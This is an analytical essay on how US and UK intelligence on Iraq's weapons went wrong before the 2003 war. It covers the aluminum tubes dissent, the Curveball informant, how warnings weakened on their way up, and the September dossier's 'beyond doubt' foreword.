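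This method of counting gives an agency that has studied centrifuges for decades the same weight as one that has not. The official in charge of analysis across the agencies complained that the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE" (the Department of Energy). Readers could not easily correct for this. A CIA paper of September 2002 called the Army's center the "national experts on conventional military systems" but referred to those who thought the tubes were for rockets only as "some" in the intelligence community. The CIA's public paper that October, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, contrasted "most intelligence specialists" with "some" and did not identify the dissenting agencies, an omission that the Carnegie Endowment (2004) criticized.

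The agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence could have examined the dispute properly. It offered to meet about the tubes in the spring of 2002 and again in the summer. According to the committee, the CIA said in early August that it was not ready to discuss its position. But the CIA said it proposed a committee assessment that month, which was unfinished when Congress asked for the NIE. The committee said its members could not work on both the assessment and the NIE in three weeks, and that they saw no reason to meet once the NIE had come out with each side's position in it.

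Some of the time pressure was avoidable. On July 22 the chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had asked for an estimate on covert action that would also assess Iraq's weapons programs. The CIA's congressional office did not pass the request to the officer who later produced the NIE, and he said he could have started then. The committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* quotes an Energy Department analyst who was used to months of meetings with "a little bit of blood on the floor" and who said that this time "lots of good scientific debate did not occur." The committee, like the WMD Commission, still did not blame haste for the main errors. That is probably right for the tubes, since the agencies had already been arguing about them for eighteen months.

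Another Energy analyst told the senators that the NIE was fair because "we got our position in there". But the agencies in the majority never had to explain why tubes they believed were for a nuclear program had the exact dimensions of a rocket.

When the CIA did address the rocket in papers for senior officials over the following winter, it called this explanation a probable Iraqi "cover story". One memo suggested that Iraq was exploiting press reports of the American disagreement. But Iraq had declared the rocket in 1996, years before the disagreement began, and Energy saw no reason for Iraq to have falsely claimed then to be using a banned alloy. CIA analysts had doubted that the declared tubes were made of that alloy until IAEA tests confirmed it in February 2003. The cover story theory came from the presumption that Iraq must be hiding weapons. It allowed the CIA to dismiss Energy's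 strongest evidence, the tubes' match with a real rocket, because a good cover story would also match one. But a cover story would not have helped Iraq much, because, as the former head of its enrichment program pointed out after the war, Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

The dissent reached the White House. Condoleezza Rice's staff heard of the Energy experts' doubts almost a year before she spoke publicly about the tubes in September 2002, according to officials quoted in the New York Times investigation *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that President Bush received a one-page summary of the NIE in early October. It included a sentence stating that INR and Energy believed the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons, but the sentence gave no reasons and did not mention that Energy ran the nuclear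 laboratories.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed with the CIA that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on other signs: attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, efforts to keep nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and DIA cited most of these signs too, but said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that the program had restarted.

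| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Had the program restarted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | Not shown |

Agreement between experts normally makes a reader more confident in their conclusion, but here each side rejected evidence the other considered essential. A reader might reasonably have trusted Energy about the tubes, because it knew centrifuges best, and trusted the CIA and DIA that the remaining evidence was too weak by itself. That reader would have agreed with INR, the only agency outside the majority, even though each step of the argument had support from within the majority. The NIE's readers saw only that nearly everyone agreed. The commission thought that setting out each agency's view might have exposed the conflict.

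Energy's reasons for agreeing were poor. Nobody had shown that Iraq had obtained any of the equipment, and Energy conceded that nothing tied the magnets to nuclear work. The NIE wrongly stated that many workers at the planned magnet plant came from Iraq's old centrifuge program. Energy was also the only agency to put much weight on the African uranium story, and the main reports behind it turned out to come from forged documents. At the September meeting, the officer in charge of the NIE questioned Energy's representative about this reasoning but still did not fully understand it. A former senior intelligence officer later said that the position had "made sense politically but not substantively".

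Energy's own analyst came close to confirming this. He told the commission that Energy "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding its program, but insisted that nobody had pressured the department. Both statements can be true, because people may stop short of an unwelcome conclusion when they can guess how others will receive it. A more innocent possibility is that, after the surprise of 1991, Energy feared underestimating Iraq again.

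*Iraq* (2002), a note from Energy's Office of Intelligence dated September 13, had already combined doubts about the tubes with a judgment that other signs showed an "intention to rejuvenate" the nuclear program. So whatever the agency's motive, it did not adopt this position as a last-minute compromise. But in the NIE's Key Judgments less than three weeks later, Energy went much further and agreed that the rebuilding was under way.

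Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls the Energy Department "the only consistent bright spot" in the affair. Its engineering analysis deserves that praise, but the department also agreed that Iraq's nuclear program was active. That made its dissent about the tubes easy to ignore, because a leader could accept all of it and still believe that Iraq was building a bomb. Administration officials later defended their claims by pointing out that even Energy had agreed about the program.

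### INR and the Air Force

INR objected to the conclusion as well. It accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and thought he was making at least a limited effort to maintain the necessary capabilities. But it thought the evidence was too weak to show a coherent program, so it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. In the Key Judgments, Energy's disagreement took up one sentence in parentheses, while INR had a separate text, which the opening paragraph of the declassified *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) directs readers to.

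INR also gave its own reasons for doubting that the tubes were for centrifuges, which the Carnegie Endowment quotes. Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested the tubes in ways that did not suggest centrifuges, and had been unusually careless about keeping the purchases secret. But INR relied on Energy for the engineering. When Energy accepted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, INR was left arguing against the nuclear experts it was citing. INR's position was still the closest to the truth of any in the NIE, though it slightly overstated Iraq's nuclear activity.

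The Air Force dissented on the drones that the majority thought Iraq would use to spread biological agents. It thought their small size suggested they were for reconnaissance, though it granted that almost any such aircraft could carry an agent. The CIA's weapons analysts had discussed other uses for the drones in a 2001 paper. They left most of this out of the NIE because, they said, its subject was ways of delivering weapons of mass destruction. A reader would have assumed they had considered the other uses and rejected them. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had meant the drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare.

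An INR analyst also disagreed with the majority about the drones but did not join the Air Force's footnote. When Senate staff asked why, he called it "probably an example of the speed of the process". An estimate can therefore show too few agencies dissenting and too many agreeing.

A related doubt about the drones did eventually change the CIA's position. The draft NIE said that Iraq's order for mapping software of the United States "strongly suggests" an interest in attacking American territory. A CIA analyst then learned that the supplier's website had offered the software together with the autopilots Iraq wanted, so the buyer may have ordered it by accident. Several analysts asked for softer wording as the agency heads met to approve the text, but their request reached George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, only after the meeting. He kept the word "strongly" because the agencies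 had already agreed on the text and the new information was unconfirmed. By November, the Air Force, the Army and DIA were saying that the software did not necessarily show any intention to attack the United States. In early March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, the CIA told Congress that the order might have been inadvertent.

### What readers need from a recorded dissent

Readers may be unable to judge a dissent even when it names the dissenting agency, states that agency's conclusion and appears on the same page as the majority view. They also need to know which step of the majority's argument the dissenters dispute, and whether the majority's conclusion would still hold if the dissenters were right. For the tubes, it would have been enough to add one sentence saying that, without them, the CIA and DIA would not say that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

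They also need to know what each agency based its view on. Giving experts more votes would not have solved the problem, because the Army's center was nominally expert too. Readers would have judged its opinion very differently if they had known that its analysts had not compared the tubes with Iraq's declared rocket. If the agencies that had simply gone along with the CIA had said so, readers would have seen a much smaller majority.

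The majority should have to answer the dissenters' best evidence in writing. The CIA would then have had to defend its claim of a cover story against the 1996 declaration, and the Energy Department could have pointed out the problem. All this need not make an estimate too long to read. One allied service sets out each agency's view wherever they differ, and its papers average about 17 pages, compared with 55 for the average NIE.

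Finally, a reader should be able to see what evidence would settle the disagreement and whether anyone has tried to get it. In October 2002 that evidence was the specifications of the Italian Medusa rocket. The CIA had decided it did not need them, and obtained them in November 2003, eight months after the invasion. The Medusa's requirements were slightly looser than those for Iraq's tubes and slightly stricter than those for comparable American rockets.

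## Curveball: how a warning weakened on its way up

The Energy Department's dissent on the tubes at least reached the NIE's readers. Doubts about Curveball, the informant behind the estimate's judgment on biological weapons, reached senior CIA officials before the war but did not reach Colin Powell.

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. From early 2000 he told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories, which inspectors could not find. He claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident at one of them killed 12 workers. But his employer had fired him in 1995, and travel records later showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA came to think that he had lied to win permanent asylum.

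### One informant, a hundred reports

The Germans would not let American intelligence officers question Curveball, saying that he disliked Americans and spoke no English. They sent summaries of what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of DIA that deals with human informants. The service circulated 95 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

In December 2000, American analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq was still making at least three agents. A year later the NIE stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and it cited "multiple sensitive sources" for its claim about mobile factories. Apart from Curveball, the sources were two informants who had supplied one report each and a third whom DIA had already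 declared a fabricator.

The NIE also described Curveball as "credible". Analysts apparently meant only that the factories he described were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy. Nobody had properly checked whether he was. Defense HUMINT considered itself a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. Analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and whether the machinery would work, but they could not find out from their desks whether he had held the job he claimed. Defense HUMINT then took the analysts' enthusiasm as proof that he was reliable.

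Signs of trouble appeared early. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met Curveball for a medical check, to see whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service that received his reports told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

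Satellite pictures also contradicted Curveball, showing a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Most analysts decided the wall was temporary, because the Iraqis had once broken through part of it and rebuilt it. On February 9, 2003, four days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors visited the site and found that the wall was permanent.

### From a lunch to a memorandum

In the autumn of 2002 James Pavitt, head of the CIA's spying arm, the Directorate of Operations, wanted to press the Germans for access to Curveball. The chief of the division that dealt with Germany raised the matter with a German intelligence representative over lunch in late September or early October. By the division chief's account, the German answered that seeing Curveball would be "a waste of time". He said Curveball was crazy, had had a nervous breakdown and might be "a fabricator". He also warned that his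 service would publicly deny all this to avoid embarrassment.

The division chief says he told Pavitt's office, the analysts at the CIA's weapons center (WINPAC) and his subordinate for the region, whom the commission calls the group chief. But he thought the news was "no big deal", because he assumed the agency had other evidence and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

John McLaughlin, who had been the CIA's deputy director at the time, argued in an April 2005 statement that officers should have put the German's remark into a formal notice immediately and withdrawn some or all of the reports, which might have exposed the problem before the NIE appeared in early October. The criticism is fair, though the German had spoken privately and his service still officially stood by Curveball.

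In December it became likely that the president or another senior official would soon give a speech on Iraq's weapons. McLaughlin's executive assistant called a meeting for December 19 to settle how far the CIA trusted Curveball. Before the meeting, the group chief e-mailed several senior operations officers. She wrote that, "although no one asked," she thought Curveball had access to some of what he described and had been "embellishing, a bit" while he needed help with resettlement. She added that the Germans had developed "some doubts" and that the CIA had been unable to vet him.

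By her own account, the group chief went much further in the meeting. She repeated what the German had said at lunch, pointed out that Curveball's information had improved markedly over time and then fallen off once he had the equivalent of a green card, and told everyone present that the CIA should not rely on him. A WINPAC analyst argued just as hard that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another informant. The group chief replied that the confirmation showed only that he had been to the places he described. The analyst questioned whether the group chief knew the reports well enough to judge them. Both women remember the exchange as heated.

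The executive assistant considered the analyst the "master" of the case and looked to her for answers. The next day he sent her a draft memorandum on the meeting to check. It said that American agencies and several foreign services had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and gave five reasons. It acknowledged that "legitimate questions" remained because the Germans refused access. A question-and-answer section further down mentioned that the Germans "may now be downgrading" their view of his reliability.

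The analyst wrote back to ask why the operations side had not shared this last piece of information. The group chief remembered describing the German's remarks in front of the analyst the day before, which is hard to reconcile with the analyst's question unless she was asking for a written evaluation. The commission found no sign that anyone else received the memorandum, so the group chief apparently had no chance to correct the summary of her objection. The executive assistant said he would have used the memorandum to brief McLaughlin. McLaughlin remembered only a passing remark about some issues with Curveball.

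The group chief also tried going through Pavitt. She says she and the division chief met him and his deputy, Stephen Kappes, within a day or so, and that Pavitt told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and should leave it to the analysts. Pavitt does not recall the meeting, though he agrees that the judgment belonged to analysts. Kappes does not specifically recall it either, and the division chief did not remember it when the commission interviewed him a second time. If the group chief is right, Pavitt returned the question to analysts who could assess the machinery Curveball described but had no way to assess his reliability.

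### The days before the speech

In late January 2003 Powell began long meetings at CIA headquarters to review the intelligence for his speech. On January 24 the CIA asked the Germans for transcripts of Curveball's interviews by the end of January 27. On the 27th the CIA's station in Germany replied that it was still trying to get them. It reported that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information and that "the source himself is problematical". The station deferred to headquarters but urged "the most serious consideration" before anyone used such material on so important a subject.

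The CIA had meanwhile sent a draft of the speech to several offices for checking. The division chief says he crossed out the passages based on Curveball, called McLaughlin's executive assistant and met McLaughlin that afternoon. He recalls that when he warned that Curveball might be a fabricator, McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true."

McLaughlin says he has "absolutely no recall" of this conversation and would never have let Powell use the material if anyone had made the doubts clear to him. His calendar shows a meeting with the division chief on January 28, but he says it was about something else, and a document from the time supports this. The executive assistant remembers neither the telephone call nor a draft with passages crossed out.

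Some evidence supports the division chief's account. An officer who was checking the speech for risks to secret sources remembers him complaining that the Germans themselves thought Curveball was a "flake". The officer says he e-mailed this concern to another of McLaughlin's aides, who does not remember it. The group chief and Pavitt both remember the division chief telling them that he had warned McLaughlin. Neither was in the room, so they cannot confirm what he said. But the group chief remembers hearing about it shortly afterwards, which makes it less likely that the division chief invented the conversation after the war.

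On February 3 the executive assistant asked the division to check on Curveball's "current status/whereabouts". He wanted to avoid "unwelcome surprises", such as Curveball talking to reporters. The question had shifted from whether Curveball was telling the truth, which the group chief had asked, to whether he might embarrass the government. The division sent an e-mail the same day, apparently in reply. It first covered Curveball's whereabouts, his history of being uncooperative and the Germans' consent to public use of his information, before reporting that the Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information" and suspected that he had not had direct access.

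On February 4 the officer who had met Curveball in 2000 wrote to the deputy head of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons about his own doubts. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* quotes the deputy's reply: "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". The deputy added that "the powers that be" probably had little interest in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The reply is good evidence of how one official regarded the doubts, but it gives only his guess about what his superiors thought.

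That night Tenet, the CIA's director, called the division chief for the telephone number of another foreign service. The division chief says the call came at around midnight, and that when he reminded Tenet that the German reporting had problems, Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet says the call came in the early evening and nobody mentioned Curveball. In a seven-page statement quoted in The New York Sun's *CIA Questions Timing of Findings on Faulty Iraq Intelligence*, he called it "stunning and deeply disturbing" that nobody had brought him the information, if it was true. Powell's former chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, later alleged intentional deception. Tenet called the idea that he would knowingly let Powell make a false statement "repugnant", according to ABC News' *Former CIA Chief Denies Accusations He Misled Powell Before Iraq Invasion*.

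The WMD Commission took no sworn testimony and did not decide who was right. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard about the doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case. It found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed any of the doubts to Powell. The documents suggest more strongly that the warning weakened as it moved up than that anyone hid it. None of the division's messages that the commission quotes contains the word "fabricator". McLaughlin also reasonably asks why, if his critics were so sure, none of them objected after the speech, or that spring, when the CIA and DIA were preparing a public paper on trailers found in Iraq that resembled the ones Curveball had described.

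### Why the warning lost its force

The commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the chain of command. The group chief, for example, could repeat a German's private remark in a room with colleagues, but in her e-mail to superiors she probably kept to what she could support, and the Germans' official position was still that Curveball was reliable. The executive assistant then shortened an argument he had found less convincing than the analyst's. The possibility that Curveball had invented his story was lost without either of them needing to write anything false.

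Knowledge of the problem was also divided, as the interviews show.

| Official | Knew of the doubts? | Knew how much depended on Curveball? |
|---|---|---|
| Division chief | Yes, from autumn 2002 | Not until late January 2003, he says |
| Pavitt | Knew that he was hard to handle; the group chief says she told him more | Not in December 2002, he says |
| Kappes | Yes, in general terms | Not until after the war, he says |
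| Executive assistant | Yes | Yes |
| WINPAC analyst | Yes | Yes |
| McLaughlin | Disputed | Yes, according to his assistant |

To see how serious the problem is, an official needs to know both how doubtful a source is and how much the judgment depends on him. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that an informant is lying. If five others have independently told the same story, analysts can drop him and lose little, but if he is the only source, there is a 40 percent chance that they have no evidence at all. The executive assistant knew both facts about Curveball. He told the commission that without Curveball, the biological judgment would have had one other human source, "but not much more". But he and the analyst seem to have thought the dispute had been settled in Curveball's favor, in which case they would have seen nothing to tell Powell.

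The reassurances McLaughlin received had a similar weakness, since almost all of them depended on Curveball's own story or on other people's opinion of it. McLaughlin recalls hearing that Curveball had produced close to a hundred reports, that an independent laboratory had found his designs workable, and that four intelligence services had met in 2001 and judged his reporting credible. He also took the Germans' permission to cite the information as a sign of their confidence, but according to the division's e-mail of February 3, they gave permission without vouching for Curveball. The only independent evidence on McLaughlin's list was documents that UN inspectors had found, which suggested that Iraq had once considered mobile production.

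In its letter to the president, the WMD Commission advised policymakers to subject every important assessment to "sharp questioning". Powell had done this for days, but his questions could not bring out the doubts about Curveball, because some of the people answering him did not know of them and others thought they no longer mattered.

### The fabricator who came back

Powell told the Security Council about four informants on the mobile factories. He described Curveball as an engineer who had been present while a factory was producing agents. Another was an Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam, had introduced to DIA. Defense HUMINT had questioned the major in February 2002 and circulated one report, in which he said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged that he was making things up.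 In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so, and senior policymakers heard that he was unreliable.

But Defense HUMINT did not recall the report or attach the notice to it. The report stayed unmarked in analysts' databases, so analysts had to remember that a notice existed and recognize that the report came from the same man, which its text did not always make clear. In July 2002 his claim began to reappear in intelligence papers. It then went into the NIE, the President's Daily Brief and Powell's speech.

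A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended the February 2 and 3 meetings on Powell's speech. He said he did not realize the passage under discussion came from the major. He had also cleared the major's report for public release without noticing that his own service had discredited it.

Correcting the later papers was harder still, because the agencies had no system for recording which sources each paper used. For most CIA reports, analysts could not tell whether a series came from one informant or several. When an informant turned out to be lying, nobody could list the judgments that needed review. The NIE, for example, cited a *Vanity Fair* article for the major's claim, and the article quoted him as an unnamed defector. Even if DIA had recalled its own report, a search for papers citing that report would have missed the NIE.

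The reporting from the remaining two informants also proved unreliable. One took back his story in October 2003, but as of March 2005 DIA had not recalled or corrected his report. The CIA discovered that the other was not the direct source of the information it had attributed to him.

### Steps that would have carried the warning further

The executive assistant could have attached the group chief's objection, in her own words, to his memorandum. McLaughlin would have had an extra page to read, and a few more people would have seen details about a secret source. But this would not have been enough, because her e-mail said only that Curveball had been "embellishing, a bit". Objectors should also have to state the worst explanation they think plausible and what they want the reader to do about it. The group chief could have written that Curveball might have invented the story and that Powell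 should not use it. Some people, however, will write more cautiously if they know that senior officials will read their words unedited.

The division could have addressed its warning to McLaughlin by name and recorded when he received it. Instead it relied on aides, meetings and telephone calls, and two years later a presidential commission could not establish what he had heard. A rule requiring named recipients and a record of receipt would take up senior officials' time, and they could no longer say afterwards that nobody had told them. They cannot read every complaint about every informant, so the rule should cover only sources who are essential to a main judgment.

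The CIA could also have required McLaughlin to explain in writing, before Powell's speech, why he trusted Curveball when the station in Germany had reported that nobody could verify what Curveball said. Writing an answer takes time, and the speech was close. If the answer was not ready, Powell would have had to drop one of his most alarming claims, and under such a rule officials will sometimes drop claims that are true. The answers may also become a formality. The commission found that the CIA's existing procedure for vetting informants could turn into "checking the boxes".

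The most useful step would have been to keep a dependency record listing the sources behind each main judgment, how many reports each source supplied, and which later papers repeat them. The entry for the mobile factories would have shown about a hundred reports from one man and one from each of the other sources. The division chief could have learned in October 2002, rather than late January, that Curveball was "it". When DIA discredited the major, someone could have looked up which papers to correct, if the record also traced press articles to the people they quoted. The record would be tedious to keep and valuable to an enemy spy, so agencies would have to identify informants by code and restrict who could read it.

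None of these steps would have proved that Curveball was lying. The CIA established that only in March 2004, when it questioned him and he could not explain the wall. Tenet had to intervene personally to arrange the interview, and several senior German officers threatened to resign over it. The CIA and DIA withdrew all of Curveball's reports that May, after analysts had pressed the point, with some harm to their careers. But Powell did not need proof to drop a claim. During the same meetings at the CIA, someone told him of doubts about the reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Niger, and he left those reports out of the speech.

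## How summaries and public claims removed the doubts

Colin Powell never heard the doubts about Curveball. Other doubts did reach leaders on paper, but in places where a busy reader was unlikely to look. The NIE said that the agencies "know even less about the current status of Iraq's nuclear program" than they had known before the Gulf War. The WMD Commission pointed out that this sentence came on page 13, after the estimate had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding the program. Given how much the agencies had missed before that war, the sentence was a warning that they could be badly wrong again, in either direction.

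The NIE ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length. Few leaders read it all, and the commission thought its length gave the impression that plenty of evidence supported the Key Judgments, the short summary at the front. That summary carried fewer caveats than the full text. In July 2004 John McLaughlin, by then the CIA's acting director, conceded that the Key Judgments were not adequately qualified, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. He denied that the NIE had unduly swayed policymakers toward war.

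### How "we assess" disappeared

The National Intelligence Council normally writes a classified estimate first and then a public version based on it. On Iraq it started with the public version, after the White House asked in May 2002 for an unclassified "White Paper" on Iraq's weapons. No current classified estimate existed. When senators requested a classified National Intelligence Estimate in September, the council worked on both papers at once. Staff later tried to make the two match, and in doing so removed phrases such as "we assess" from the Key Judgments.

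Those two words show that a statement is the analysts' inference. Without them, the statement that Iraq had restarted chemical production looks like a report of something the agencies had observed, such as an order for aluminum tubes.

The CIA published the White Paper on October 4. In a 2011 summary of his research, written for the American foreign policy institute FPRI, the political scientist Joshua Rovner compares it to a brochure, with color photographs and without the phrases "we judge" or "we assess".

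The Key Judgments also left out how analysts had approached the question. Analysts told the commission that they had leaned toward the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had. That is a sensible way to decide whether soldiers need gas masks, but the NIE's readers were deciding whether to go to war, and nobody told them that analysts had leaned this way. The CIA did give such a warning in its paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaida, which openly described its method as aggressive "dot-connecting".

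### The President's Daily Brief

The commission saw only a limited selection of articles from the President's Daily Brief, but it found the same faults in them as in the NIE, only worse. The articles often gave no sign of uncertainty. They attributed information to several sources when it came very largely from one. Some titles, which were too short for caveats, were more alarming than the text below them.

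Repetition made this worse. The commission described "a daily drumbeat of reports" that looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same informant. Suppose a reader is 50 percent sure that Iraq has mobile weapons factories and then sees five articles about them, each twice as likely to appear if the factories exist as if they don't. A reader who treats the articles as independent evidence will become 97 percent sure, but if all five came from Curveball, they count as one report and the reader should be only 67 percent sure.

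Leaders could increase the number of articles without meaning to. When a senior official asked the briefer a question, the answer usually went out to other readers in the same format. One official's curiosity about Iraq could therefore produce a run of articles, which other officials might take as a sign that the subject was becoming more urgent. The commission suggested that by October 2002, people who had read such articles for months may have taken the NIE's confidence levels to be higher than intended.

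### The September dossier

Blair announced on September 3, 2002, that his government would publish what it knew about Iraq's weapons. John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, took charge of the document, and it appeared on September 24.

People still disagree about the dossier's purpose. Butler's committee thought the government wanted support for a general move away from containing Iraq, not for a particular course of action. Brian Jones, the defense intelligence specialist who had objected to the draft, wrote in the New Statesman (2006) that it was meant to prepare the ground for joining a probable war. Chilcot's inquiry concluded in its full report (Iraq Inquiry, 2016) that the government designed the dossier to "make the case" that Iraq's disarmament was urgent. On all three accounts the dossier was partly advocacy, and the government wanted it to carry the JIC's authority. Rovner quotes a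 Downing Street press officer who suggested issuing it in the JIC's name because that "makes it more interesting to the media."

One of the dossier's main sources was a JIC assessment of September 9 on how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons if attacked. The JIC had written it for military planners, who have to prepare for the worst. Butler found that the dossier's drafters used these precautionary judgments but combined separate points and dropped the caveats. They also left out a March 2002 JIC paper's description of the intelligence as "sporadic and patchy", and a report that Iraq had "lost" the ability to make warheads that would spread chemical or biological agents effectively.

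The surviving drafts show how individual phrases changed. On September 17 defense intelligence specialists asked for more cautious wording, and Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, sent his own comments. By September 19 the statement that Iraqi forces "may be able" to deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes had become a statement that they "are able" to. Tony Cragg, the deputy chief of defense intelligence, later agreed that Scarlett had tightened the language to meet Campbell's points and not the specialists'. Scarlett said he had matched the text to the original intelligence report, which contained no caveat. SIS withdrew that report after the war.

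The September 19 draft also said that Saddam would use such weapons "if he believes his regime is under threat". Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, called this "a bit of a problem", because it supported the argument that Iraq was dangerous only if attacked. Scarlett's staff had removed the phrase by the next day. Scarlett said Powell's e-mail had prompted them to look again but that the decision was their own, because recent reports linked the weapons to Saddam's regional ambitions. He may have been right about those reports. But the JIC had judged on September 9 that Iraq was unlikely to use the weapons before an attack, and the published dossier said that Saddam did not regard them only as a last resort.

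Scarlett did refuse some changes. Campbell wanted to say that certain machines were "required" for enriching uranium, but the published text kept the weaker statement that Iraq "could" use them for that purpose. Scarlett also toned down the passage on the aluminum tubes and removed it from the summary, so the British public got a more careful account of the tubes than the NIE's readers did.

Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that nobody had decided to leave out the limits of the intelligence. He thought they might have been omitted because the executive summary was a collection of judgments, with no obvious place for them. His explanation is plausible, and the American Key Judgments had the same problem.

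### "Beyond doubt"

Blair signed the dossier's foreword, which Campbell had largely written after conversations with him. Most of the foreword's main claims went further than the dossier, and the dossier went further than the JIC's papers.

| Subject | JIC papers | Dossier | Foreword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | "Very little intelligence" on the program (March 2002); recent intelligence "indicates" production (September) | "We judge" that Iraq has continued to produce agents | The intelligence has established "beyond doubt" that Iraq has continued to produce weapons |
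| Nuclear weapons | Iraq is pursuing a weapon, but there is "very little intelligence" (March 2002) | Iraq has sought equipment and uranium, but cannot build a bomb while sanctions work | "Beyond doubt" that efforts to develop nuclear weapons continue |
| 45 minutes | Munitions "could be" with units and ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes | Some weapons "are deployable" within 45 minutes | Military planning "allows for" some to be ready within 45 minutes |
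| Threat to Britain | Not formally considered | Iraqi missiles could reach British bases in Cyprus | "A current and serious threat to the UK national interest" |

Campbell's first draft, dated September 16, already contained the words "beyond doubt". It also said that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London, but that line was removed. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later called the removal "unfortunate".

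Campbell sent the draft to Scarlett, who rewrote the opening line and added a sentence to the paragraph that contained "beyond doubt". In the same paragraph, Sir David Omand, another JIC member, replaced "the JIC reports to me have" with "the assessed intelligence has", just before the disputed phrase. Neither man changed the phrase. The Iraq Inquiry found comments from only one other member, who wanted "papers" changed to "work" to make a freedom of information claim less likely to succeed.

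Scarlett later said he had checked the foreword for accuracy and consistency with the dossier, but regarded it as a policy statement by the prime minister. He should still have caught the phrase when checking for consistency, because the dossier's own summary said only that the JIC "judged" production to have continued. Chilcot concluded that the committee should have told Blair plainly that the intelligence had not established either claim beyond doubt.

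Blair told the inquiry that he had believed it "beyond doubt", and that writing "it is clear that", as the JIC had in March, would have had the same effect. The March paper did call it clear that Iraq was pursuing "a policy of acquiring WMD", but that is different from producing the weapons, and the paper reported almost nothing about production. The inquiry accepted that Blair was sincere, but objected that Parliament and the public could not be expected to separate his belief from the JIC's findings.

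### How Brian Jones's objection was answered

Two specialists objected in writing that the draft's claims were too certain. Jones, who ran the defense intelligence branch for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, wrote to his director, Paul Roper, on September 19. He objected to the claim that intelligence "shows" continued production of chemical agents. He was surer about biological agents, because of the reports of mobile factories, but would not say that he "knew". The next day his chemical weapons expert sent Roper a longer list of objections, which also covered Blair's foreword. The expert wrote that the intelligence they had seen had "NOT established beyond doubt" that production continued.

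The SIS report that Jones could not read, dated September 11, came from a new source and appeared to confirm that Iraq was producing the weapons. To protect the source, SIS had restricted it to a few senior readers.

| Official | Had he read the SIS report? | What he did about the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Joe French, chief of defense intelligence | Yes | Expected the specialists to receive the report or its background; approved the dossier |
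| Tony Cragg, his deputy | No | Read Jones's note after hours, thought it repeated a known complaint, and was away from the next day |
| Paul Roper, Jones's director | No, an SIS officer described it to him by telephone | Assumed that those making the final judgment would take it into account |
| John Scarlett, JIC chairman | He knew that it supported the judgment | Believed that the specialists would see it; took the lack of further comment as agreement |

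Each of them could reasonably think someone else had dealt with the problem, but nobody with the technical knowledge to evaluate the report had read it.

Roper remembers asking Jones whether he was saying that there were no such weapons in Iraq. Jones answered that on balance he believed there were, but with less conviction than the draft expressed. Jones had objected to the draft's confidence, but Roper asked him whether the weapons existed, and his honest answer to that question made the disagreement sound minor.

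Jones later testified that by September 19 he felt "the shutters were coming down" on the dossier, The Independent reported. The MP Alan Beith pointed out in the House of Commons that Jones's note never reached the JIC (Hansard, 2004). Lord Hutton, a judge who examined the dossier while investigating the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, was satisfied that senior officials had considered Jones's concerns. But those officials lacked the expertise to assess them, and two had not seen the SIS report. Butler and Chilcot both concluded that SIS should have let the specialists see the report, and that withholding it had made the dossier's claim about chemical production stronger than the intelligence justified. SIS withdrew this report too after the war.

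With Jones's wording, the dossier would still have said that Iraq had probably continued to produce chemical agents, so it would not have become a case against war. But Blair would have found it hard to write "beyond doubt" in the foreword when the main text said "probably".

### Did political pressure change the judgments?

Many critics called this politicization, meaning that officials shaped assessments to fit what leaders preferred, either under pressure or because they anticipated what leaders wanted. The WMD Commission found no politicization. It relied heavily on the analysts themselves, who all said that political pressure had never made them change a judgment. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization had investigated in November 2003 and also found none, using a definition that covered analysts who slant their work to please. The officers in charge of the NIE said policymakers had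 pressed them only about the deadline.

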